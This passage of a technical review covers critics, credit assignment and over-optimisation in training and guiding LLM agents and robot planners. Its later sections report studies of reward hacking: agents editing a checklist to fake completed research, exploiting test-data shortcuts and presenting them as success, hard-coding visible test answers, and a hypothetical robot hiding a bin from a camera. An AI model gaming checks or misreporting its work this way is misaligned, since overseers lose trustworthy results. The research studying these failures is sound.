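Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, found the same weakness in agents. They tested PPO's critic on household tasks and online shopping by comparing its ranking of pairs of actions with the results of repeated continuations. The critic's accuracy fell as the number of remaining steps grew, and was close to chance for the decisions furthest from the end, where the planner most needs a critic.

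Their system, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, the probability $p_t$ that the task will eventually succeed. A step earns credit for raising this probability:

$$\delta_t = p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

SCALE adds up these changes over the following steps, with less weight on later ones, to get a success advantage $A^S$. It then adds this to PPO's usual advantage $A^V$:

$$A = A^V + \beta\, c\, A^S.$$

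The constant $\beta$ sets the overall influence of the success signal. The factor $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the predictions currently are and is the product of two measures of accuracy. For example, suppose 40% of attempts succeed. Predicting 0.4 every time would give a mean squared error of 0.24. If the critic's error is 0.12 and its predictions are not systematically too high or too low, both measures equal 0.5 and $c$ is 0.25. If the critic does no better than the constant guess, $c$ is 0 and training uses only the ordinary advantage.

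If a task's only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, the usual value is already the probability of success, so in principle SCALE's second output adds no information. It may still help the critic learn, and an ablation on AppWorld with Qwen3-8B as the planner supports this. PPO scored 26.7% and SCALE scored 49.1%. When the critic still learned to predict success but the planner got no credit from the predictions, the score was 44.0%.

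Even without the success output, the system scored 39.9%, well above PPO. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from other differences between the two training set-ups.

### Continuations where the critic is likely to be wrong

Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine a critic with a limited number of continuations. If the critic's estimate for a state is $V$ and $n$ continuations from that state have an average value of $\bar{G}$, the refined estimate is

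$$\tilde{V} = \frac{V + n\bar{G}}{1+n}.$$

The critic's prediction therefore has the same weight as one continuation. If the critic predicts 0.5 and two of three continuations succeed, the refined value is 0.625. The system calculates the planner's advantages from these refined values and also trains the critic on the continuations' results.

FOCUS allocates continuations by calculating how much one more is likely to reduce the error in each state's value. After one attempt from every state, a state that the critic rated at 0.9 gets a priority of 0.071 if the attempt failed, but only 0.005 if it succeeded. A state rated at 0.5 gets 0.031 either way. Most continuations therefore go to states where the result contradicted a confident prediction.

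The agents in these experiments work for so long that they periodically have to summarise their history and continue from the summary. FOCUS treats everything between two summaries as one step, so it assigns credit more coarsely than a method that scores each tool call.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on three kinds of task and gave every method the same generation budget. BrowseComp-Plus requires searching a large collection of documents, DeonticBench requires applying laws and regulations to a case, and LocBench requires finding the file that a software change should modify. These are the percentages of correct answers on new tasks:

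| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | DeonticBench | LocBench, first file named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 45.9 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 52.4 | 70.1 |
| VinePPO | 46.6 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| FOCUS | 55.4 | 56.5 | 72.4 |

The 90% confidence interval for the gain over GRPO runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus and from 0.6 to 7.7 on DeonticBench. On LocBench, the interval includes zero. VinePPO did worse than GRPO on all three benchmarks, so its advantage in maths did not carry over to long tasks with a fixed budget.

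When Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues placed the continuations at random, accuracy on DeonticBench fell to 52.7%, about the same as GRPO's. Placing them where success and failure both seemed likely gave 55.9%, so FOCUS's formula may matter less than using some sensible rule. With Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model that scored 73.4% before training, FOCUS reached 76.3% and GRPO 74.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

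Late in training, GRPO's planners also made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer straight after a summary, even when they still needed to read more. The researchers suspect this happens because GRPO gives every step the same credit. If a premature submission happens to be right, GRPO reinforces the decision to submit early along with every other step.

### Step-level credit without a critic

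The failure of whole-attempt scores doesn't prove that a critic is necessary. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts that GRPO's baseline is wrong for long tasks. GRPO compares every step with the chance of success at the start, although that chance may be much higher after a good search and much lower after a bad one. The paper found that this mismatch tended to grow with the number of turns, and that PPO was stable but slow because its critic needed time to become useful.

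Their alternative, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), compares the steps in successful attempts with the steps the planner currently takes. A small embedding model represents each step and its context as a point, so that "find a sponge" and "look for a sponge" are close together. HPO then finds a score $v$ that separates the two sets of points as well as possible:

$$\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}\left[v(z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\left[v(z)\right].$$

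The difference between two points' scores cannot exceed the distance between the points, so similar steps get similar scores and a rare step cannot get an extreme one. HPO blends this step-level score with GRPO's score for the whole attempt.

On seven question sets that required searching for information, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 44% accuracy when trained with HPO, compared with 40.5% with PPO and 39.5% with GRPO. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the model trained with HPO succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 89% for PPO and 87% for GRPO. The extra calculation added less than 1% to the training time. These results show that HPO can outperform training with an ordinary critic, but the study didn't compare it with newer critics.

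HPO's step-level score measures how closely a step resembles successful attempts, so it shares some of the weaknesses of DGAP's imitation score. A useless step that appears in most successful attempts may score well. The whole-attempt score partly offsets these errors.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, look for the decisive steps directly. Their method, CSO, builds its training data from the planner's failures:

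1. The planner attempts many tasks, and the researchers keep the failed attempts.
2. At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternatives.
3. A language-model judge scores the original step and the alternatives. A step is a candidate if the original scores low and at least one alternative scores high.
4. The planner continues from the better-scoring alternatives to the end of the task.
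5. If an attempt now succeeds, the new step and the original form a training pair, and the planner learns to prefer the new step.

The planner, an 8-billion-parameter model, answered 35.9% of 103 research questions before this training and 49.5% after it. The best competing method reached 44.6%, or about five fewer questions. CSO trained on only 16% of the steps. When the researchers skipped step 4 and trusted the judge, they got six times as many training pairs, but the planner scored only 43.6%.

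A success after the replacement doesn't prove that the replaced step caused the failure. The planner might have succeeded on a second try with the original step. For example, if every continuation has a 20% chance of success regardless of the step, five continuations will include at least one success 67% of the time. Running the original step again the same number of times would show which replacements made a difference.

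Some of the gain also comes from the stronger model's knowledge. When both steps in each pair came from the planner itself, the score was 42.7%.

### Training a household planner

Liu and colleagues' results include ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks in which the planner writes commands such as "cool lettuce with fridge". These are success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Training method | Step-level credit | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
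|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | No | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| PPO | Ordinary critic | 54.4% | 80.4% |
| GiGPO | Comparison of steps from the same state | 86.1% | 90.8% |
| SCALE | Critic that also predicts success | 93.4% | 97.4% |

An ordinary critic helped the larger planner slightly and left the smaller one far behind GRPO. GiGPO has no critic, but it beat both PPO and GRPO by comparing the actions that different attempts took from the same state. On these tasks, assigning credit well to individual steps mattered more than whether a method used a critic. BEACON, which also has no critic, reached 94.5% with the larger model, only 2.9 points below Liu and colleagues' system.

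ALFWorld carries out every valid command perfectly, so these planners never had to learn that a robot often drops objects. If a robot's motor skills are unreliable, training could teach the planner to avoid steps that the robot performs badly.

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues train an agent's high-level planner together with the component that carries out the steps. They argue that a policy that chooses one action at a time has trouble identifying which early decisions led to a distant result. Training both levels complicates the critic's estimates, because the value of "find a sponge" changes whenever the robot gets better at finding things.

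### Keeping the critic up to date

A critic's Q values become outdated when the planner's later choices improve. Suppose an early planner often puts the sponge away unused, so "find a sponge" has a Q value of 0.4 and "find a towel" has 0.6. Training then teaches the planner to use the sponge, which raises the Q value of "find a sponge" to 0.9. A critic that still relied on the old values would score the towel higher and train the planner away from the better step. The critic doesn't need updating for this reason if the planner is fixed.

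VinePPO's values are always current because the current model writes the continuations. FOCUS and SCALE keep training the critic alongside the planner. Shan and colleagues also put the planner's size and recent success rate in the critic's prompt. When they tried GPT-5 as an untrained critic, this information reduced its error from 0.164 to 0.129. Their own 8-billion-parameter critic, trained on the planner's results, had an error of 0.051. Knowing how a particular planner tends to fail evidently helped more than greater general ability.

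Updating the critic doesn't always improve it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the error of PPO's critic fell and then rose, which is why SCALE keeps checking the critic's reliability. FOCUS's critic improved steadily on LocBench, where its ranking of states increasingly agreed with the results of continuations.

An outdated signal can still be useful if it is stable. One version of HPO compares the planner with a fixed collection of successes gathered before training. This version did about as well as the one that used new successes, and its results varied less between runs. The fixed collection also provides a signal when every new attempt fails.

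### When to train and when to leave the planner fixed

Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with CHAI, a method that leaves the planner fixed and uses a critic to choose among five proposals. CHAI improved faster at first because it could benefit from the critic immediately, but its final performance was often lower. Choosing among five proposals limits how far behaviour can move from the original planner's, while repeated training can make a rare step common. CHAI also took about four times as long to run.

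Li, Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison with a single judge. On the easiest questions, their planner scored 46.2% alone, 56.2% when the judge chose among five proposals at every step, and 61.5% after CSO training. There were only 39 such questions, so the gap between the last two scores is about two questions. The training also used proposals from a stronger model, but the trained planner no longer needed five proposals and a judge for every step.

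Training the planner makes most sense when it will do many similar tasks, its results can be checked automatically, and its weights are available. A policy gradient also needs some successes to learn from. If the planner almost never proposes a useful step, neither selection nor an ordinary policy gradient will find one quickly, and demonstrations or a stronger model's suggestions will help more.

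Leaving the planner fixed is better for a closed model or a small number of tasks. It also makes the critic's errors easier to undo. If a critic wrongly gives low scores to plans that use towels, an operator can switch it off, but a planner trained on those scores will keep avoiding towels until someone retrains it or restores the old weights.

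## What happens when selection favours the critic's errors?

A faulty critic can do damage even when it only chooses among candidates. Suppose the reward measures exactly what people want, so the only errors are in the critic's estimates. Even if those errors average zero over all the steps the planner proposes, the steps the system runs tend to be overestimated, because they are chosen for their high scores.

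### Why the winning candidate is usually overrated

A candidate's score is its true value plus the critic's error. It can come top because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and usually both play a part. The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose each has a true value of 0.5, and the critic's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

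| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Selection does no harm here, since any candidate would have done equally well, but the scores misleadingly show a large improvement. Such scores can also let a candidate pass a threshold it should fail. If 0.5 is the planner's average, every candidate has a true advantage of 0. A single candidate passes a threshold of 0.1 only 16% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 16 has an expected score 0.18 above the average and will usually pass. A threshold that works for one candidate is therefore too low for the best of many.

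Selection does help when the candidates really differ. Suppose their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner of 16 then scores about 0.75 on average and has a true value of about 0.62. In general, if $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors, and both are normal, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

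If the plans' true values and the critic's errors have equal standard deviations, half of the top-scoring plan's expected lead over the average is real. During a routine stretch of a task, the true values might have a standard deviation of only 0.02. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.1, about 4% of the lead is then real, and choosing the top-scoring plan from 16 candidates gains less than 0.01 in true value on average.

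### When more candidates make the plan worse

In these examples the errors are equally large for good and bad steps, so extra candidates never lower the true value. They can lower it when the largest errors fall on poor steps. This is likely if the critic has few records of strange steps and the planner proposes one only occasionally.

Suppose the planner in the spill example proposes "cover it with flour" 2% of the time. This makes a paste and ruins the attempt, but the critic was never trained on this step and scores it 0.9. The planner proposes the vacuum 50% of the time, the sponge 30% and the table 18%. The critic scores these correctly, at the same true values as before: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3.

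| Candidates | Chance that flour is among them | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.87 | 0.22 |

The first few candidates help because they make the sponge more likely to appear. Further candidates mostly make flour more likely to appear, and flour is always selected when it does. This is over-optimisation, in which the estimated score keeps rising while the true result gets worse. The critic's average error over the planner's proposals is only 0.018, so a test on typical proposals would barely reveal the problem.

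In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) uses the same counting argument and tests it on a problem with known values. Each action moves a point across a plane, and the action's value depends on how close the point ends up to a goal. The training data contained only moves inside a small disc. The candidates came from inside and outside the disc, but the best possible move was always inside.

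With 256 candidates, a critic trained by temporal-difference learning chose moves that were on average 0.08 worse than the best candidate, and almost never chose one outside the disc. A critic trained to recognise which goals tend to follow an action chose moves that were on average 0.98 worse than the best candidate, and 94% of them were outside the disc. Random choices would have been only 0.57 worse. As the number of candidates grew, the moves chosen by the second critic had higher scores but lower true values.

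On eight simulated robot tasks, the same type of critic was nearly perfect at telling goals that followed an action from unrelated ones. But choosing a step requires comparing several actions for one goal, and a critic that distinguishes goals well can still be bad at comparing actions.

### A robot policy that collapsed

A severe case of over-optimisation comes from Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*. They used critics to guide MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model with 5.5 billion parameters, on simulated table-top tasks. The model generated several candidate movements, each a sequence of ten motor commands, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. These are success rates over 500 attempts for each group of tasks:

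| Task group | No critic | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Gentler guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 77.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% |

The critic predicted the opposite trend. In the first group, the winner's predicted lead over the average candidate grew from 0.224 with four candidates to 0.446 with 16, and it also grew in the other three groups.

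The gentler guidance used the same critics but never chose between finished candidates. While the model generated a movement, a small network nudged it in a direction that should raise the critic's score. Success rose by about one point overall, a small but statistically significant gain. Kim and colleagues argue that the nudged movements stayed close to those the critic had data on, while selection favoured rare movements that the critic overrated. They also checked that the ranking wasn't reversed and that the candidates were independent.

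The collapse was specific to this model. When Kim and colleagues tested two other robot policies, best-of-N selection changed success by between −0.4 and +1.6 points. The candidates were also short movements rather than steps in a plan. A language-model planner chooses among commands, many of which have the same effect, so it may have fewer ways to stray from the critic's data. Applying the result to planners is an inference from the shared mechanism.

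### Over-optimisation in text

Some direct evidence comes from language models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers rose to 512. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model scored complete answers rather than steps in a plan.

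In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), the planner was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that wrote commands in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and learned from a critic trained on 10,000 attempts. After 400 training steps, the planner's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the critic's scores kept rising. Using the critic to select among up to 32 candidates led to no comparable collapse in this study, and it improved the early planners considerably and the later ones slightly.

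The difference may arise partly because training can move a planner further from its original behaviour than selection can. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with a four-legged robot in a simulated maze, where a learned model scored each plan by predicting how close it would bring the robot to its goal.

An optimiser adjusted each plan up to 90 times to improve its predicted result. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten adjustments and was 23.4 after 90, although the predicted error kept falling. The scorer picked the best of eight heavily optimised plans 12.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. The same scorer succeeded 22.0% of the time when the eight plans came from a generator trained on recorded movements, so its accuracy depended on where the plans came from.

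### Advice that was worse than none

A language-model judge can also misdirect a search. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited such judges, which they call critics, in automated machine learning (AutoML), where the task is to find a good model and settings for a table of data. Each search could try eight of 96 configurations. After each trial, a language model read the results so far and named the next configuration. The control search had no critic and chose at random. Both searches kept the configuration that did best on validation data.

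Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the control on 7 of 8 datasets. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The typical loss was about 0.03, but on the Adult dataset the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even perfect advice could have raised the AUC by less than 0.01 on any of the eight datasets, because random search already did nearly as well as possible.

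The losses came from errors that pushed the search in the same direction round after round. Suppose that 10% of the configurations are good. Eight random choices include at least one good configuration about 57% of the time. Advice no better than a random choice leaves this chance unchanged, and a poor trial can't displace the best result so far. But if the advice steers four of the eight trials towards configurations that are always poor, the chance falls to about 34%, because only the other four trials can find a good one.

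Du and colleagues tested this by corrupting a search policy that worked well. Replacing all its choices with random ones lowered AUC by less than 0.005 on every dataset. Replacing them with the worst available choices eventually lowered AUC by more than 0.01, but on most datasets this required corrupting 60% to 90% of the choices. In a typical run on Adult, Llama-3.1-8B kept describing the first configuration it had tried as good while proposing worse ones.

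A planner has only part of this protection. If a critic's errors are random, using it to choose among the planner's candidates is on average no worse than taking the planner's first proposal. But a robot can't keep the best result so far, because it can't undo a step it has carried out.

Stronger judges did much less harm. These are the changes in AUC relative to having no critic, on six of the datasets:

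| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| Bank marketing | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-g | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one on most of the six datasets, so size alone didn't determine the result. Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because Llama-3.1-8B had done badly on them, which makes the other models' improvement look somewhat larger than it would on randomly chosen datasets.

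Another version added a validation gate, which replaced the judge's next choice with a random one whenever a trial didn't improve on the best result so far. Over six datasets, the judge did 0.0054 worse than random search on average without the gate and 0.0005 better with it. The gate removed the average loss but gave almost no benefit over random search, which needs no calls to a language model.

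The large losses also depended on the short search. The 8-billion-parameter model's loss on Adult disappeared with 250 configurations and 20 trials. In tests on text classification, forecasting and document retrieval, the same model had little effect or helped slightly. The audit is evidence that a judge can do serious harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Outdated critics and unfamiliar states

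A critic's estimates become less reliable as the planner changes, but a small change may not matter. In Choudhury's experiments, a critic trained on the original planner's attempts still helped the planner from the next round. When the critic chose among 16 candidates, it raised that planner's success rate from 73.9% to 84.3%. It had raised the original planner's success rate by less, from 64.9% to 67.9%.

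A fixed planner can cause the same problem, because selection changes which states it reaches. One overrated step may lead to a state that the planner rarely reached in the recorded attempts. The critic has little data there, so its next error may be larger, and the planner may also be less competent. The worst-case bound on a critic's losses likewise adds up errors step by step.

The MolmoAct2 results suggest that this kind of accumulation happened, because success fell further than single fatal movements would explain. If each failure came from one fatal movement, and the critic chose a fatal movement whenever one was among the candidates, then having four candidates per choice would give each attempt four times as many chances for a fatal movement. In the first task group, success would fall from 75.4% for the model alone to about $0.754^4$, or 32%, but it actually fell to 10.4%. In the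 second group, the same calculation gives 47%, but actual success was 1.0%. Movements that would have been harmless individually probably became harmful in combination, by taking the robot somewhere neither the model nor the critic could handle.

In a hierarchical system, an error at the upper level becomes the lower level's goal. Liu, Fang and colleagues' maze robot had one component that chose places to go and another that moved the legs. In failed runs, 14.3% of the chosen places were next to a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs, and a few were inside one. The leg controller can't fix such a plan. Choosing among plans from the trained generator cut the share of places inside walls from 2.31% to 0.31%.

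### What the remedies can and can't fix

Collecting new data is the most direct way to correct the critic's errors. If the critic overrates flour, the robot tries flour, the attempt fails, and the next version of the critic learns from the failure. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) retrained a critic this way over ten rounds, with 20 new attempts per task in each round. Their simulated robot chose among 32 candidate movements, twice the largest number in the MolmoAct2 tests, and its success rate improved.

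Their results also depended on how varied the training tasks were. After training on a single task, selection made the robot worse at picking up objects it hadn't practised with. After training on 144 tasks, selection improved its performance on unfamiliar objects too. Success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, with most of the gain coming after the training tasks included soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects. The two robot studies used different models, critics and tasks, so fresh data may not fully explain their opposite results. The method also requires the system to make the mistakes it learns from, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when a mistake could delete someone's files.

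Ensembles average the scores of several critics. If ten critics made independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the winner of 16 equal candidates would be overrated by 0.06 on average instead of 0.18. But critics trained on similar data tend to make the same errors. Choudhury trained several critics on different parts of the data, and all their scores kept rising during over-optimisation. Agreement between critics is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

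A pessimistic estimate lowers a step's score when the critic's estimate is uncertain. In the spill example, subtracting 0.2 from the score of any unfamiliar step would put flour at 0.7, below the sponge. The same penalty could reject an unfamiliar step that works, such as "find a towel". Pessimism also depends on detecting that uncertainty. The MolmoAct2 critics were ensembles of ten, and the system subtracted half the standard deviation of their scores, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

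Yu and colleagues measured unfamiliarity more directly. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. With 512 answers per question, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school maths problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning problems. Such a penalty can keep a reward model's worst mistakes from deciding which answer is chosen, but it can't make a poor reward model informative. On the harder problems, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer reached 22.1%.

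Using fewer candidates makes a rare, overrated step less likely to appear among them. The best number in the spill example is around eight, but finding it requires measuring true success. Even four candidates were too many for MolmoAct2.

A more gradual limit is to keep the choice of plans close to the base planner's distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-N, which is more likely to choose high-scoring candidates but doesn't always choose the top one. With many candidates, this approaches the exponential reweighting formula. In the flour example with β = 0.25, the robot uses flour 8% of the time and the expected value is about 0.65, compared with 0.22 when it always takes the highest-scoring of 64 candidates.

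Training can penalise divergence from an earlier planner for the same purpose. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that such penalties keep a model from drifting into nonsense that exploits flaws in its reward. Choudhury penalised divergence from the previous round's planner because that planner had supplied the critic's data. Performance still fell when the planner was trained against one critic for too long, and retraining the critic allowed further improvement.

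None of these methods guarantees that the critic helps, so the same tasks also need to be run without it as a control. A second control that picks one of the same number of candidates, N, at random would separate the critic's effect from anything else that changed along with the sampling. Both controls require measuring true success, which can take many attempts. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% at two standard errors takes about 550 attempts with the critic and as many without it, while a collapse as large as MolmoAct2's would be obvious after a dozen.

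## What happens when the score rewards the wrong thing?

In the flour example, the critic is wrong about a step. A plan can also turn out badly even when the critic predicts the reward correctly, if the reward leaves out something people want.

Suppose a robot clears up after dinner and earns a reward of 1 if the table is empty at the end of the evening, and 0 otherwise. A guest has left a full plate on the table to take a phone call. Putting the plate in the bin nearly always leads to an empty table, so an accurate critic gives that step a high value. These figures are invented:

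| Step | Probability under μ | Q: chance of an empty table | Chance of an empty table and a guest who has eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "put the plate in the bin" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "ask whether the guest has finished" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "wipe around the plate" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The base planner seldom proposes the bin, since few people write about throwing away a guest's dinner. Feedback from the critic weakens this protection. The next table shows the results if the system uses the critic for this one choice and the base planner continues afterwards:

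| Use of the critic | Empty table | Empty table and a guest who has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Filter at an advantage of 0 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Best of 8 candidates | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Best of 64 candidates | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The filter improves both results because it removes the pointless wiping. Selecting from more candidates keeps raising the score, but more guests lose their dinner.

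The remedies for a faulty critic don't help here. New attempts confirm the value of 0.95, several critics would give the same value, and a penalty for unfamiliar steps has no effect once the step is in the data. Staying close to the base planner helps only partly, because the planner already proposes the bad step. Wahi (2026) makes the general point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small change in behaviour can be enough to exploit a flaw near the starting point.

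The performance difference lemma still holds when the reward is wrong, but it guarantees only a higher expected return, and the return includes only what the reward function measures. A plan grounded in a reward should score well in the actual room, but people may still not want the result.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used small grid worlds to measure the gap between a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers intended. In one of them, a short route passes through a hazardous area. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The prompt didn't explain the goal, so part of the gap may reflect confusion about the task.

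The researchers also trained open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Training raised that reward but widened the gap. Finer credit assignment didn't fix this, because crediting each step more accurately can't add a missing goal to the reward.

### Gaming a score without any training

A planner can exploit a reward that measures the wrong thing even if its weights stay fixed. When its prompt contains the scores of earlier proposals, as in ReAd's refinement loop, it can infer what kinds of plans score well and propose more of them. If this raises the score while the plans' true quality stalls or falls, it is called in-context reward hacking.

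Pan, He and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), using essays instead of plans. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a language model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and wrote feedback, and another copy revised the essay. Three human annotators then scored each version by the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

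When GPT-3.5 both wrote and evaluated the essays, its scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of GPT-3.5, given one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, produced scores close to the human ones, so the conversation seems to have caused most of the inflation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were still rising in the later rounds.

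Pan and colleagues also varied whether each of the two copies saw one or three earlier rounds. GPT-3.5's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both copies saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three than with one. When one copy saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way.

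This suggests using an evaluator that doesn't see the planner's conversation, but that may not be enough. The separate copy of GPT-3.5 never influenced the revisions, and an author model that revised its essays to raise that copy's scores might have learned to exploit it too. ReAd's critic already reads the simulator's state instead of the dialogue, but it would still favour putting objects in the bin if the reward were for an empty table.

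Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study, led by a different Pan, of feedback loops through the environment. A language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but the tweets became more toxic. The model in the essay study failed at what it was asked to improve, whereas this one succeeded but did harm that the score didn't measure. The robot with the plate makes the same kind of mistake as the model revising tweets.

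Later in 2024, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues showed in *Honesty to Subterfuge* that a model given repeated feedback can find exploits it almost never finds in one attempt. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again, it edited the checklist in 2% of trials. The three other models did so at rates of up to 97%, and more capable models tended to find the exploit sooner.

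This seems to contradict the essay study, in which the stronger model did better. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 both wrote and evaluated the essays, so the evaluator improved along with the author. McKee-Reid and colleagues used a fixed reward, so a more capable model was better at finding the reward's flaws. Their task also could not be completed honestly, so the high rates are a poor guide to ordinary work.

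An exploit can also outlast the conversation if someone saves it in a prompt for later use. Wahi describes a change to a production prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Evidence from 2026

Current agents do much of their work in loops like this, and several studies have checked the results against a measure the agent can't see. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to build a model that predicted well on a public test. The agents, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could repeatedly revise their programs and check the public score.

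Each task contained a shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so a program could look up a device's past results instead of learning a general pattern. A hidden test used new devices. Across all tasks, language-model judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

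A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment barely changed the rate. Agents cheated in 55.6% of runs without this instruction and 56.3% with it.

The figures include more than dishonesty, because the judges also counted ordinary optimisation that led to a solution with the same gap. An analyst told only to lower the public error might well look up past results. Most agents mentioned or questioned the shortcut in the runs that used it, but DeepSeek questioned its validity in only 1.1% of those runs and usually presented it as a success. The study didn't compare repeated feedback with a single attempt, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the repeated feedback caused.

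*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tracked coding agents' test results over repeated rounds of work. The agents built 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, and could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but extra rounds didn't reliably close the gap between their visible and hidden test scores. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew late in the process.

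In the clearest case, an agent first wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed in combination. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, although some of the gap may arise because combining features is harder. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits either explanation.

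Other tests have found much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in 13.9% of runs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in Prasad and colleagues' study, so the choice of task and the definition of an exploit probably matter more than which model is tested. These results show that current agents can get high scores without producing the intended result, but not how often this happens in general.

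### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose the robot's designers notice the lost dinners and subtract 1 from the reward whenever a camera records food going into the bin. The robot can still earn 1 by moving the bin behind a door and then taking the plate there. Moving the bin earns nothing by itself, and throwing the food away in view of the camera earns 1 − 1 = 0.

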